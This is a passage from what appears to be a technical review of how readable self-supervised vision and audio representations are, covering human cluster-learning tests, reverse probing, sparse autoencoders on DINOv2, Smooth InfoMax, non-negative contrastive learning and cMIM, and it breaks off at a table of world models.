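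Reconstruction has a clearer advantage for factors that change between the two copies. An ideal contrastive code drops them, according to the theorem on content and style, whereas the reconstruction objective in the VAE-like model of Bizeul and colleagues favours keeping them. That model also recognised objects better than earlier VAEs, though it still did worse than the methods without a decoder on more complex images.

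Researchers can't use any of these guarantees to tell whether a particular photograph encoder has found meaningful dimensions. Klindt and colleagues report that low training loss is a good sign of recovery in their experiments, but they acknowledge that observations alone can't show whether the real factors are normally distributed. Researchers still have to examine a real encoder's dimensions one by one, with labelled examples or a decoder.

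## How well people and probes can read decoder-free representations

Even without a decoder, a researcher can see which photographs have similar codes and ask whether a person would group them the same way. Because people look only at real photographs, this avoids the problem that a decoder can fill in plausible details missing from the code, such as a lawn under every dog.

### Can people learn a model's categories?

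Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) ran such a test on two encoders trained without labels in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. MoCo-v1 uses a contrastive loss, and SeLa learns codes and sorts photographs into clusters at the same time. SeLa had 3,000 clusters, and Laina and colleagues divided MoCo's codes into the same number with k-means, which assigns each code to the cluster with the nearest average.

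Each participant saw ten random photographs from one cluster and then chose which of two new photographs fitted better. Only one of the two belonged to the cluster, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. 25,829 people worked on about 12,000 different tasks, including the tests of descriptions discussed below.

To compare the clusters with human categories, Laina and colleagues calculated each cluster's purity from its ImageNet labels:

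purity = 1 − H / log 1000

H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, and ImageNet has 1,000 labels. A cluster of only snow leopards has a purity of 1, and one with 32 equally common labels has a purity of about 0.5. The table shows accuracy for some of the purity ranges, with ten clusters per range. The wrong photograph came from either a random cluster or the cluster with the most similar average code.

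| Purity | SeLa, random cluster | MoCo, random cluster | SeLa, similar cluster | MoCo, similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 89.8% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 96.5% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 74.8% |

People scored 99.0 per cent on 20 ImageNet classes when the wrong photographs were random. They did almost as well on clusters with a purity of only 0.5 to 0.6, so a cluster can make sense to people without matching any ImageNet label. SeLa, for example, separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, which share one label in ImageNet.

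People did much worse when the wrong photograph came from a similar cluster. Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 clusters probably split the data too finely. But they did not run this harder test on ImageNet's own classes, and many people given ten examples would also struggle to tell two similar dog breeds apart. So the low scores are weak evidence that the encoders' finer distinctions are meaningless.

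Laina and colleagues took the same number of clusters from each purity range, starting at 0.3, so the accuracies do not show what share of all 3,000 clusters people can learn. They did not test an autoencoder or clusters based on simple properties such as average colour, which people might also learn easily. Ross and colleagues found in their slider study that a similar task with example pictures did not distinguish models that the slider task clearly separated.

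A second test replaced the ten examples with a short description. With descriptions written by people, accuracy was 78 to 84 per cent in the lowest purity range and 94 to 99 per cent in the others. With ImageNet's class names, it was 95.6 per cent. For SeLa's least pure clusters, accuracy was higher with descriptions than with examples (84.2 against 71.8 per cent). Some of these clusters consisted of blurry or grainy images, which the description "low quality photo" makes clearer than ten examples do.

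Automatic descriptions did nearly as well. A program captioned every photograph, then chose for each cluster the caption most similar to others from that cluster and least similar to those from other clusters. Accuracy with these captions ranged from 79 to 99 per cent.

### Predicting clusters from human concepts

Experiments with thousands of people are too expensive to repeat for every new encoder. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* replaces the people with a linear predictor, which uses a list of the concepts in a photograph to predict which cluster the photograph's code belongs to. The list combines ImageNet's human labels with the outputs of classifiers trained on other labelled datasets, which add objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and photographic styles.

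The score is based on the mutual information between cluster and concepts:

I(cluster; concepts) ≥ H(cluster) − prediction loss

H(cluster) is the uncertainty about a photograph's cluster before the predictor sees its concepts, and the prediction loss measures the uncertainty left afterwards. The study converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, called normalised mutual information (NMI). Using more clusters raises the information, so the study uses 1,000 clusters for every encoder.

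This reverse direction can detect combinations that an ordinary probe misses. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers and places its codes in four clusters at the corners of a square:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red apples | green cars |
| Bottom | green apples | red cars |

A vertical line separates apples from cars, but no straight line separates red from green, so a linear probe for "red" fails. The reverse predictor can still identify each cluster by adding up points. For the red-apple cluster, it can give one point for "red" and one for "apple", and it can score the other clusters in the same way. A photograph of a red apple then gets two points for its own cluster, one each for green apples and red cars, and none for green cars. The encoder therefore puts red apples in a recognisable place, although no single direction represents red.

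The study tested contrastive methods, methods that match altered copies without negatives, clustering-based methods, and older methods with hand-designed tasks. The table gives results for some ResNet-50 encoders and their linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

| Encoder | How it learns | NMI | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on labels | predicting labels | 83.2 | – |
| OBoW | clustering | 71.5 | 73.8% |
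| MoCo-v3 | contrastive | 71.5 | 74.6% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | clustering | 70.9 | 74.3% |
| BYOL | matching copies without negatives | 70.5 | 74.4% |
| PCL-v2 | contrastive with clustering | 68.9 | 67.6% |
| DINO | matching copies without negatives | 68.7 | 75.3% |
| SimCLR | contrastive | 65.6 | 69.7% |
| MoCo-v1 | contrastive | 55.9 | 60.6% |

Encoders with higher probe accuracy usually have higher NMI, but PCL-v2 and DINO have almost the same NMI even though DINO is nearly 8 points ahead on the linear probe. Methods that use clustering during training tend to have higher NMI than their probe accuracy would suggest. This may be partly because the test measures clustering.

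The network trained on labels has an advantage because the concept list includes the ImageNet labels it learned to predict. These labels also explain much of the progress from MoCo-v1 to MoCo-v3. Adding scene labels to the ImageNet labels raised MoCo-v1's NMI by 2.9 points but MoCo-v3's by only 0.3. MoCo-v3's clusters match ImageNet's classes more closely, so other kinds of concept add little.

None of the encoders was an autoencoder or a masked autoencoder. The ranking compares only reconstruction-free methods and supervised training, so it does not show whether reconstruction would give more readable clusters.

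### A comparison that includes an autoencoder

Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, did include one. They trained the same kind of encoder in three ways on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from German cities. Barlow Twins matched altered copies of a photograph. A denoising autoencoder removed random noise from photographs. The third method, relative patch location, here meant predicting where in a 3 by 3 grid a patch came from.

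Paulke and colleagues studied how the encoders represent roads, buildings, vegetation, cars and people. For cars, they took one photograph at a time and fitted a vector that picks out the cars when compared with the code at each position, using human-drawn outlines as the correct answer. If an encoder represents cars consistently, the car vectors from different photographs should lie close together and far from the vectors for people.

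| Encoder | Separation of concepts (silhouette score) | Match between clusters and concepts (NMI, 0 to 1) | Accuracy of labelled regions (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.43 | 0.47 | – |
| relative patch location | 0.53 | 0.64 | 34.9% |
| Barlow Twins | 0.54 | 0.73 | 42.1% |
| denoising autoencoder | 0.73 | 1.00 | 45.7% |

The silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, is higher when vectors lie closer to vectors for the same concept than to vectors for different concepts. The last column shows how well regions predicted from the codes overlap with the true ones. The autoencoder did best on all three measures, and clustering its vectors separated the five concepts perfectly. Barlow Twins often mixed up cars and people.

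This is direct evidence in favour of reconstruction, but it comes from a small experiment. Cityscapes has 2,975 training photographs with detailed labels, whereas contrastive methods usually train on over a million images. Paulke and colleagues also shrank the photographs to 128 by 256 pixels. Street scenes may suit Barlow Twins badly, because one crop of a photograph may show a parked car and another crop of the same photograph only trees. Road, buildings, vegetation and cars cover over 79 per cent of the pixels, and a pixel loss favours such large areas. The paper does not report how the scores vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead is due to chance.

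The vectors also depend on hand-drawn outlines. They show that an encoder represents a known concept consistently, but a person might not find that concept in the code without the outlines.

### Splitting a code into features

A sparse autoencoder searches a trained encoder's codes for concepts without using labels. It approximates each code as a combination of a few features from a large collection. One reason to use more features than the code has dimensions is that a code can store more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart, provided that only one concept is present at a time. At least one of the numbers changes for more than one concept, so the two numbers lack the clear meaning that each arrow has.

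If a is a code from the encoder, the sparse autoencoder approximates it as

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

The sparse autoencoder learns the direction vectors d₁ to d_c, and each z measures how strongly a feature is present. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides while keeping most of the z values at zero. This brings back reconstruction, but of the code rather than the photograph, so a sparse autoencoder cannot recover anything the encoder discarded.

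Requiring few features to be active also helps to choose the axes, which many of the identifiability results determine only up to a rotation. A rotation usually spreads one active feature over several numbers, which makes the representation less sparse. The requirement helps only if real concepts are rare enough that few occur in any one patch.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the codes from DINOv2-B. For each photograph, this encoder outputs 256 codes for patches, one for the whole image, and four "registers" that belong to no particular place. Each code has 768 numbers. The autoencoder learned 32,000 features from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Using about eight features per code, it explained over 88 per cent of the variance in the codes.

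Fel and colleagues then checked which features linear readouts use for different tasks. The 50 most important features for dividing an image into regions were all active along the edges of objects. Features for estimating distance fell mostly into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Hundreds of features were active only in the registers, and the ones they inspected represented properties of the whole image, such as its lighting or motion blur.

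Fel and colleagues found an unexpected kind of feature used for recognising objects. In a photograph of a rabbit, it is active nearly everywhere except on the rabbit, but it disappeared when they covered the rabbit. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts because each indicates that the object is in another part of the image. Someone who saw only where the feature was active would probably mislabel it "grass" or "background".

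### What the features leave unexplained

The features leave almost 12 per cent of the variance unexplained. This may be noise, but small differences can carry important information, such as the wording of an embedded text. A sparse autoencoder trained on squared error also favours high-variance directions, as an autoencoder trained on pixels does. Fel and colleagues suggest this may be why so many of their features cluster in a small part of the code space.

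Some of their other results don't fit the idea that a code is a sum of a few independent features. Three features were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Others came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. The codes of the patches in one photograph changed smoothly across it. Mixtures of only ten landmark codes per image reconstructed these patch codes as well as the sparse autoencoder did.

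Fel and colleagues therefore propose that a code is the sum of several mixtures of landmarks. One mixture might place a patch near "rabbit" among animals, and another might place it near "brown" among colours. They say their evidence is compatible with this idea but does not prove it. If they are right, a patch's position between landmarks matters, and it would be misleading to describe the code as a list of separate features.

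The number of features in a patch also depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder's setup. Fel and colleagues chose eight per code. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports an average of 76 active features out of 3,072 at layer 11 of DINOv2-B, and 552 out of 6,144 at layer 6. These numbers do not contradict each other, because the layers and training methods differ, but none is simply the number of concepts that DINOv2 represents in a patch.

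### Can people understand the features?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested sparse-autoencoder features on people. They avoided two-choice tasks because people can sometimes choose correctly without understanding the feature. In an earlier test of this kind, participants saw examples with high and low values of a feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the high examples with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one network.

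In one study, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature, nine photographs that also strongly activate it, and maps showing where it is active. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where the feature should appear. A score of 50 corresponds to a spot with average activity and 100 to the most active spot. In the other task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

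The table shows the results for six encoders. "Agreement" measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The last column gives the share of features that had a similar counterpart when Colin and colleagues retrained the sparse autoencoder from a different random start.

| Encoder | Learned from | Click score | Agreement | Confidence | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
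| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 | 64.6% |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 | 80.4% |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 | 83.7% |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 | 50.7% |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 | 50.1% |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 | 76.6% |

People could locate features from all six encoders much better than chance. They did best with ViT-B, which was trained on labels and is about the same size as the four encoders that were not. The much smaller ViT-S, also trained on labels, was only slightly ahead of CLIP and DINOv3. Separate scores for how well descriptions fitted the photographs followed the same general pattern, ranging from 0.253 to 0.274, where chance is 0.19. No threshold on these scores marks a description as correct, so they do not give the percentage of features that people can name.

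The choice of features may have favoured the encoders trained on labels. Colin and colleagues tested the features that mattered most to a linear classifier for ImageNet's classes, which supervised encoders usually learn to recognise. A test based on features for estimating distance might rank the encoders differently. Their main result is that encoders trained on labels had more readable features. They didn't test a masked autoencoder, so the study can't show whether a reconstruction loss would help too.

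People found features easier to locate and describe when they were active in a small area (the correlation with the click score was 0.91, though across only six encoders). This may help explain DINOv2's low score, because its "Elsewhere" features spread over most of the image. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and its click score was almost 9 points higher. Readability was less closely related to task performance, and the encoders with the most readable features were not the best at classifying or segmenting images.

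People also gave DINOv2 the highest confidence rating, even though they were worst at locating its features. A researcher who looks through example images and finds that the features "make sense" could easily make the same mistake.

### Stable features can still be hard to read

DINOv2's features were the most likely to reappear in a second training run but had the lowest click score, so stability and readability are different properties. Colin and colleagues used a lenient test for a match, accepting two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. Even so, about half the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had no match. Removing the unstable features changed each encoder's click score by at most 3.3 points, so those features do not explain the differences in readability.

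Fel and colleagues used a method from *Archetypal SAE* (2025) to make their features more stable. It requires every direction in the sparse autoencoder to be a weighted average of real codes, which keeps the directions close to the data. In that paper's experiments, the restriction hardly affected how well the sparse autoencoder reconstructed the codes. But the stability comes partly from the restriction, so it does not prove that DINOv2 uses the same features internally.

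Good reconstruction does not guarantee readable features either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three designs of sparse autoencoder on codes from DINOv2, SigLIP and the image classifier ViT. To score a feature, they cut photographs into 16 squares and captioned each square with a vision model. They gave a language model the captions from five photographs and the feature's activity in each square, and used it to guess the feature's concept. The language model then predicted the feature's activity in other photographs from that guess. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

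The three sparse autoencoder designs explained between 92 and 98 per cent of the variance in DINOv2 codes from a subset of ImageNet, but their average readability scores were 0.28, 0.08 and 0.43. The best design scored almost the same on DINOv2 (0.43) and ViT (0.42), and lower on SigLIP (0.32). These results do not replicate the advantage that Colin and colleagues found for supervised encoders, and they suggest that the choice of sparse autoencoder can matter more than the choice of encoder.

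A low score can also mean that the captions left out the relevant detail. Chiaburu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their automatic score and human performance, but they used two features and 14 photographs, and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. They also found that most of the common measures of feature quality they compared did not agree with one another or with the caption score, so the same features can look good or bad depending on which measure a researcher chooses.

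*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders for CLIP with versions with random weights by looking at photographs that activated their rarer features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random versions was not always obvious. The comparison was visual and not measured, but it shows that a row of similar photographs is weak evidence that training has found a concept.

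### Concepts that nobody labelled

A probe can only find concepts that it has been given labels for. In the reverse-probing study, MoCo-v2 had two clusters of photographs that both fitted the ImageNet label "French horn", but one showed people with the instrument. The predictor could not tell the clusters apart until it also received labels such as "person" and "human hand". Without those labels, a distinction that anyone could understand would have counted as unexplained.

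The score is therefore a minimum. MoCo-v3's NMI of 71.5 leaves 28.5 points unexplained. Some of that gap may come from concepts missing from the list, and the rest may come from arbitrary cluster boundaries, since k-means returns 1,000 clusters whether or not the data contain that many natural groups. We can't tell from the score how much each contributes. The comparison on street scenes is even narrower because it tests only five concepts.

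Showing people examples from a cluster avoids the need for a fixed list of properties, but it can miss properties that vary within clusters. If an encoder groups dogs by breed and also records the colour of their collars, each cluster will contain collars of many colours. People can learn to identify every cluster perfectly without discovering that the code contains collar colour.

Sparse autoencoders can find such a property without being told about it, but people still have to work out what each feature means, and they can get this wrong. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a CLIP feature for Brazilian symbols and a search for a similar feature in DINOv2. The search turned up a feature that was active on the same kind of images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. The feature had seemed to represent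 Brazil only because the first photographs were about Brazil.

An input decoder has the advantage that its reconstructions can draw a researcher's attention to properties nobody has labelled, such as the colour of a dog's collar, though the decoder may have guessed the colour. But a reconstruction would not reveal DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, because they describe a relation between a patch and an object in another part of the image. Fel and colleagues found them by splitting the model's codes into features and covering parts of the photographs.

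## Building readability into a decoder-free objective

Sparse autoencoders and post-hoc decoders help people read an encoder after training. Researchers can also change the training loss so that the codes are easier to read from the start. This may reduce accuracy, because the encoder is no longer optimized only for the original task.

### Smooth InfoMax

Denoodt and colleagues designed Smooth InfoMax as a more readable version of Greedy InfoMax, a variant of Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC). CPC trains its whole network with a single InfoNCE loss. Greedy InfoMax divides the network into modules and gives each its own InfoNCE loss, so every module must produce codes that help recognise the next moments of a recording. Each module receives codes from the one below it but sends no gradients back. The modules can therefore train in parallel on separate machines, or one at a time when the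 full network doesn't fit in memory.

Smooth InfoMax keeps these modules but gives them random codes of 512 dimensions, like those of a VAE, and adds the VAE's KL term to each module's loss:

loss = InfoNCE + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the module's input. No decoder takes part in this training.

A VAE's code space becomes usable because the decoder is trained to reconstruct inputs from randomly sampled codes. In Smooth InfoMax, the InfoNCE loss has a similar effect. If small random changes in a code changed its matching scores a lot, the module would often pick the wrong continuation, so training favours codes whose scores hardly change. As in a VAE, the KL term leaves few gaps between the codes of different sounds. A decoder trained afterwards on these random codes learns to decode whole regions of the code space instead of isolated points. A researcher should then be able to change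 a code slightly and still decode it into a meaningful sound.

Denoodt and colleagues call these properties conjectures and support them by analogy with VAEs. The analogy is incomplete because InfoNCE rewards smoothness only in what nearby moments share. It doesn't constrain how a code stores a brief event that doesn't help to recognise the sounds that follow. Denoodt and colleagues also expect the KL term to put different properties in different dimensions. This is still a hypothesis in the β-VAE work it comes from, and β-VAE has a reconstruction error that Smooth InfoMax lacks.

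### Accuracy and missing consonants

The test data were 851 short recordings of one speaker, each with three syllables, such as "gi-ga-bu", spoken in a constant tone. Each syllable combines b, d or g with a, i or u. After training, Denoodt and colleagues froze the networks and trained linear classifiers to identify the vowel or the whole syllable.

| Training | Vowel (3 classes) | Syllable (9 classes) |
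|---|---|---|
| CPC | 96.9% | 49.8% |
| Greedy InfoMax | 95.2% | 50.0% |
| Smooth InfoMax | 92.6% | 44.5% |
| supervised, on labels | 91.2% | 83.3% |
| none (random weights) | 32.4% | 9.9% |

Smooth InfoMax scores 2.7 points lower than Greedy InfoMax on vowels and 5.5 points lower on syllables. Its syllable gap with CPC is about the same size but less certain, because CPC's score has a reported uncertainty of 5.3 points.

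All three contrastive methods have trouble with consonants. They score above the 33 per cent that a classifier would get by always recognising the vowel and guessing the consonant, so their codes contain some information about consonants, but the supervised network extracts far more from the same recordings. Denoodt and colleagues attribute this to InfoNCE's bias towards slow features, because a vowel lasts longer than a consonant. They also tried a classifier with a hidden layer, which reached 73 per cent on the syllables it was trained on but did not do significantly better on new ones. They take this as a sign that some consonant information is missing, but the larger classifier may have memorised the training syllables, since there were only about 2,000.

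The post-hoc decoder gave a similar result without any labels. When Denoodt and colleagues listened to reconstructed recordings, the vowels were always right, but the consonants were sometimes unclear or wrong. This does not prove by itself that the code lost information about consonants, because the decoder was trained to minimise squared error, and a consonant takes up so little of a recording that the decoder could reproduce it poorly even if the code contained it. The poor syllable scores make it more likely that the information was lost.

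Denoodt and colleagues also mixed the codes of "bidi" and "baga" in different proportions and decoded the mixtures, and the sound wave changed gradually. This is weak evidence of a meaningful path between the words, because fading one recording out while fading the other in would look just as smooth. They report no comparable result for CPC or Greedy InfoMax, so the example doesn't show that the KL term caused the gradual change.

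### Fewer dimensions, but not necessarily clearer ones

To measure how widely the codes spread information, Denoodt and colleagues encoded two recordings, a start and a target. They found the N dimensions in which the two codes differed most on average, and copied the target's values for those dimensions into the start's code. Then they decoded the result and compared it with the decoded target. An error of 100 per cent means the copying brought the sound no closer to the target, and 0 means the sound matches the target exactly. (The formula in the paper divides by a different distance, but the reported values fit this description.) The table gives the remaining error for the third module, or the equivalent layer of CPC.

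| Dimensions copied, out of 512 | CPC | Greedy InfoMax | Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 97% | 78% |
| 64 | 82% | 81% | 28% |
| 256 | 44% | 32% | 8% |

Copying an eighth of the dimensions in Smooth InfoMax changes the sound more completely than copying half of them in the other two methods. The first two modules show the same pattern. In the second and third modules, a linear vowel classifier also gives near-zero weights to more of Smooth InfoMax's dimensions.

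Both results show that Smooth InfoMax concentrates information in fewer dimensions, but not that each of these dimensions has a clear meaning. A dimension that contains only noise incurs no KL penalty, so training tends to leave many dimensions unused. Scores on this measure improve when more dimensions are unused, regardless of what the used ones contain. If 60 of the 512 dimensions carried all the information, copying those 60 would reproduce the target perfectly, even if each of them mixed vowels, consonants and timing.

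The measure may also be unfair to CPC and Greedy InfoMax. It selects the dimensions with the largest differences, but a large change in a code can have little effect on what a decoder produces, as Du and colleagues showed for images. Smooth InfoMax's KL term pulls all dimensions towards the same scale. The other two methods have no such term, so the 64 dimensions that differ most in their codes may not be the 64 that affect the sound most.

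Nobody tested whether a listener could say what a single dimension controls. The task was also very simple, with nine syllables in three positions allowing only 729 words, yet Smooth InfoMax left more than a quarter of the error after 64 dimensions had changed. Denoodt and colleagues could not get more concentration by raising β, because they already used 0.01, the highest value at which the codes did not collapse into pure noise. Collapse is a particular risk here because an empty code raises the InfoNCE loss to at most log N per prediction, and a heavily weighted KL term can easily outweigh that.

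### Codes without negative numbers

Many contrastive losses compare two codes by their dot product, which multiplies the matching dimensions and adds up the results. Rotating all the codes together leaves every dot product unchanged, so these losses can't favour readable dimensions over mixtures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, remove this freedom by setting every negative number in the projector's output to zero:

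f₊(x) = max(f(x), 0)

They then apply the usual contrastive loss to the result.

Without this restriction, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so the loss treats them as unrelated even though both dimensions are active in both codes. With non-negative codes, the terms cannot cancel, so the dot product is zero only if no dimension is active in both. Because the loss pushes unrelated images towards low similarity, images of a dog and a lorry should end up using different dimensions, and each image should use only a few. The restriction also rules out most rotations. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the second code has a negative entry.

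Wang and colleagues prove that this can determine the code's dimensions, apart from their order and scale. They assume that images come from a set of hidden classes, that the two images in a training pair are drawn independently from the same class, and that every class has at least one image that belongs to no other. If the code has as many dimensions as there are classes and is trained with a close relative of InfoNCE, each dimension of the best code is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to one particular class.

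Two crops of one photograph usually have much more in common than two independent pictures of dogs. Wang and colleagues reply that the hidden classes can be finer than ordinary labels, and in the extreme case each photograph could be its own class. But the proof would then require one dimension per photograph, and each dimension would carry no information about any other image.

They tested the method by adding it to SimCLR and training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table's first three rows give SEPIN, which estimates how much information about the image a dimension contains that the other dimensions lack. The other rows give linear-probe accuracy.

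| Measure | Ordinary codes | Non-negative codes |
|---|---|---|
| SEPIN × 100, best dimension | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| SEPIN × 100, average of best 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| SEPIN × 100, average of all | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy, backbone | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy, all 2,048 projector dimensions | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy, 512 random projector dimensions | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy, 512 most active projector dimensions | 66.5% | 68.9% |

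Accuracy rises slightly, so the restriction does no harm on this test. The last three rows show that the two codes store information differently. With ordinary codes, a random quarter of the dimensions does almost as well as all of them, as expected if every concept is spread over the whole code. With non-negative codes, the 512 most active dimensions do as well as the full code, while a random 512 score 4.6 points lower.

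SEPIN improves only for the best dimensions, and the average over all dimensions hardly changes. Wang and colleagues report a case in which 86 of 512 dimensions were zero for every image. Their method for keeping such dimensions in use helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, but did worse than the simple version on ImageNet-100.

Users who want readable dimensions must also keep the projector, which researchers usually discard, because the restriction applies there. In a test on CIFAR-10, a linear probe on the non-negative model scored 86.2 per cent on the projector, 2.4 points below the 88.6 per cent it scored on the backbone. About 70 per cent of the numbers in the non-negative codes were zero. In the same test, a conventional penalty on large values lowered accuracy and produced codes in which only 0.03 per cent of the numbers were zero.

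The method helped much less on dSprites, a dataset of images of small white shapes. Wang and colleagues measured the mutual information gap, which is high when one dimension carries much more information about a factor than any other dimension does. It rose from 0.037 to 0.065, out of a maximum of 1. They suspect that SimCLR's usual alterations don't suit these images. The theory also describes dimensions that represent classes, so it may not fit factors such as position and size, which every image has.

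### When a readable dimension counts as a fault

Wang and colleagues also measured class consistency. For each dimension, they took the images in which it is active and calculated the share that belongs to the most common class. Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, repeated this measurement and tried to improve on it with a method called BayesNCL. Its extra network outputs a probability for each dimension of an image's code, and the dimension becomes zero if the probability is 0.5 or less. The loss is

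loss = InfoNCE(gated codes) + λ · KL(gate probabilities ‖ prior)

The prior sets the share of gates that should be open, 60 per cent for ImageNet-100.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Class consistency | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary contrastive | 1.0% | 68.3% |
| non-negative | 14.9% | 69.6% |
| BayesNCL | 36.1% | 70.4% |

Ordinary codes score 1.0 per cent because of how the score is defined. Nearly all their numbers are non-zero, so each dimension counts as active for every image, and each of the 100 classes makes up 1 per cent of the images. A dimension that recorded the size of a dog perfectly would get the same score. The comparison between the two non-negative methods is more informative, although BayesNCL's result depends heavily on the length of the code. The table uses 2,048 dimensions. With 1,024, BayesNCL scores 22.3 per cent and the simpler method 12.1; with 4,096, they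 score 24.9 and 17.6.

A dimension can also be readable without high class consistency. One dimension of the simpler model was active for grassy ground, whether a dog or an insect was on it. Most people could easily name it "grass", and it scores badly only because many classes appear on grass. Cui and colleagues treat this as a failure to separate objects from their surroundings, and BayesNCL aims to switch such dimensions off, but a researcher who wants to know whether a code records grass would find the dimension useful.

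Cui and colleagues tested whether BayesNCL loses all information about the background. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the backgrounds of bird photographs from the frozen networks' codes. It was 93.4 per cent accurate with BayesNCL and 93.3 per cent accurate with the simpler method. A linear classifier trained on labels can therefore still recover the background easily, whether or not any single dimension still represents it.

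### Training with a decoder and a contrastive loss

Another option is to keep the decoder and add a contrastive term to its loss. Livne (2025), in *Contrastive Mutual Information Learning*, does this with cMIM, which builds on the Mutual Information Machine (MIM), an autoencoder with random codes. The loss of cMIM for one input x is

loss = −log p(x|z) − log m − ½[log q(z|x) + log p(z)]

The first term is the reconstruction error, m is the new contrastive part, and the last bracket comes from MIM. The term with q(z|x) works against posterior collapse because it rewards the encoder for making its codes precise, whereas a VAE's KL term rewards adding noise to them.

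The contrastive part compares the direction of a code with the directions of the other codes in the same training batch:

m = exp(1/τ) / (exp(1/τ) + average of exp(s/τ))

Here s is the cosine similarity to another input's code and τ is a temperature. The 1 is the code's similarity to itself, so cMIM does not need altered copies of an image. With τ = 0.1, m is 0.73 if all the other codes have a similarity of 0.9, and almost 1 if they are at right angles to this one. The term therefore only pushes different inputs apart, while MIM's own loss keeps similar ones together. This training puts less pressure on the encoder to ignore colour than training it to match recoloured copies would, and the reconstruction error penalises losing colour.

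Livne trained both versions on 723 million molecules written as strings of symbols, then used a small neural network to predict three chemical properties from the frozen codes. The table gives the prediction errors.

| Property | MIM | cMIM |
|---|---|---|
| solubility in water | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| energy released on dissolving in water | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| tendency to dissolve in fat | 0.61 | 0.38 |

When the predictor was a support vector machine instead, cMIM was better on the first and third properties and slightly worse on the second (2.32 against 2.23). Both models have a reported reconstruction accuracy of 100 per cent. On 15 datasets of small images, cMIM had a better average rank in classification than MIM, a plain autoencoder, a VAE and InfoNCE, and it reconstructed about as well as MIM.

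In these tests the contrastive term improved prediction without visibly harming the decoder. But the images measured only 28 by 28 pixels, and Livne leaves larger models and the quality of newly generated samples to later work. The term also brought no gain when added to a plain autoencoder or a VAE.

Livne reports no measure of readability. The contrastive term depends only on the angles between codes, so rotating all the codes together leaves it unchanged, as it would a dot product. A user of cMIM can change a single dimension and decode the result straight away, but may find that several properties change together.

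Many of cMIM's best predictions used features that Livne took from inside the decoder, just before it outputs a molecule, instead of the code itself. With these features, the support vector machine's error for the third property fell from 0.55 to 0.24. The decoder computes these features from both the molecule and its code, so a good prediction does not show that the code contains the property, and changing the code alone would not reveal everything the predictor uses.

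## World models whose predictions cannot be watched

The codes discussed so far describe an input that a researcher can also look at. An agent that plans ahead needs codes for scenes that don't exist yet. A world model is a network that predicts how a code changes after an action. If z is the code of a robot's current camera picture and a is a movement of its arm, the predictor p estimates the code of the next picture:

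ẑ = p(z, a)

The hat marks a prediction. The agent can feed each prediction back into the model with another action, and so compare plans several steps long without moving. Kim points out that we cannot determine from recorded video alone what would have happened after a different action, so a model for planning needs data that include actions, or further assumptions.

### Five world models and what their codes support

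| Model | What its codes are trained to support | Decoder in training | How the agent chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | reconstructing pictures, predicting codes and rewards | yes | a policy trained on imagined sequences |
| MuZero | predicting rewards, long-term value and good moves | no | search over imagined moves |
| TD-MPC2 | predicting codes, rewards and long-term value | no | search over imagined actions |
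| V-JEPA 2-AC | predicting codes | no | search for actions that lead to a goal picture's code |
| LeWorldModel | predicting codes | no | search for actions that lead to a goal picture's code |

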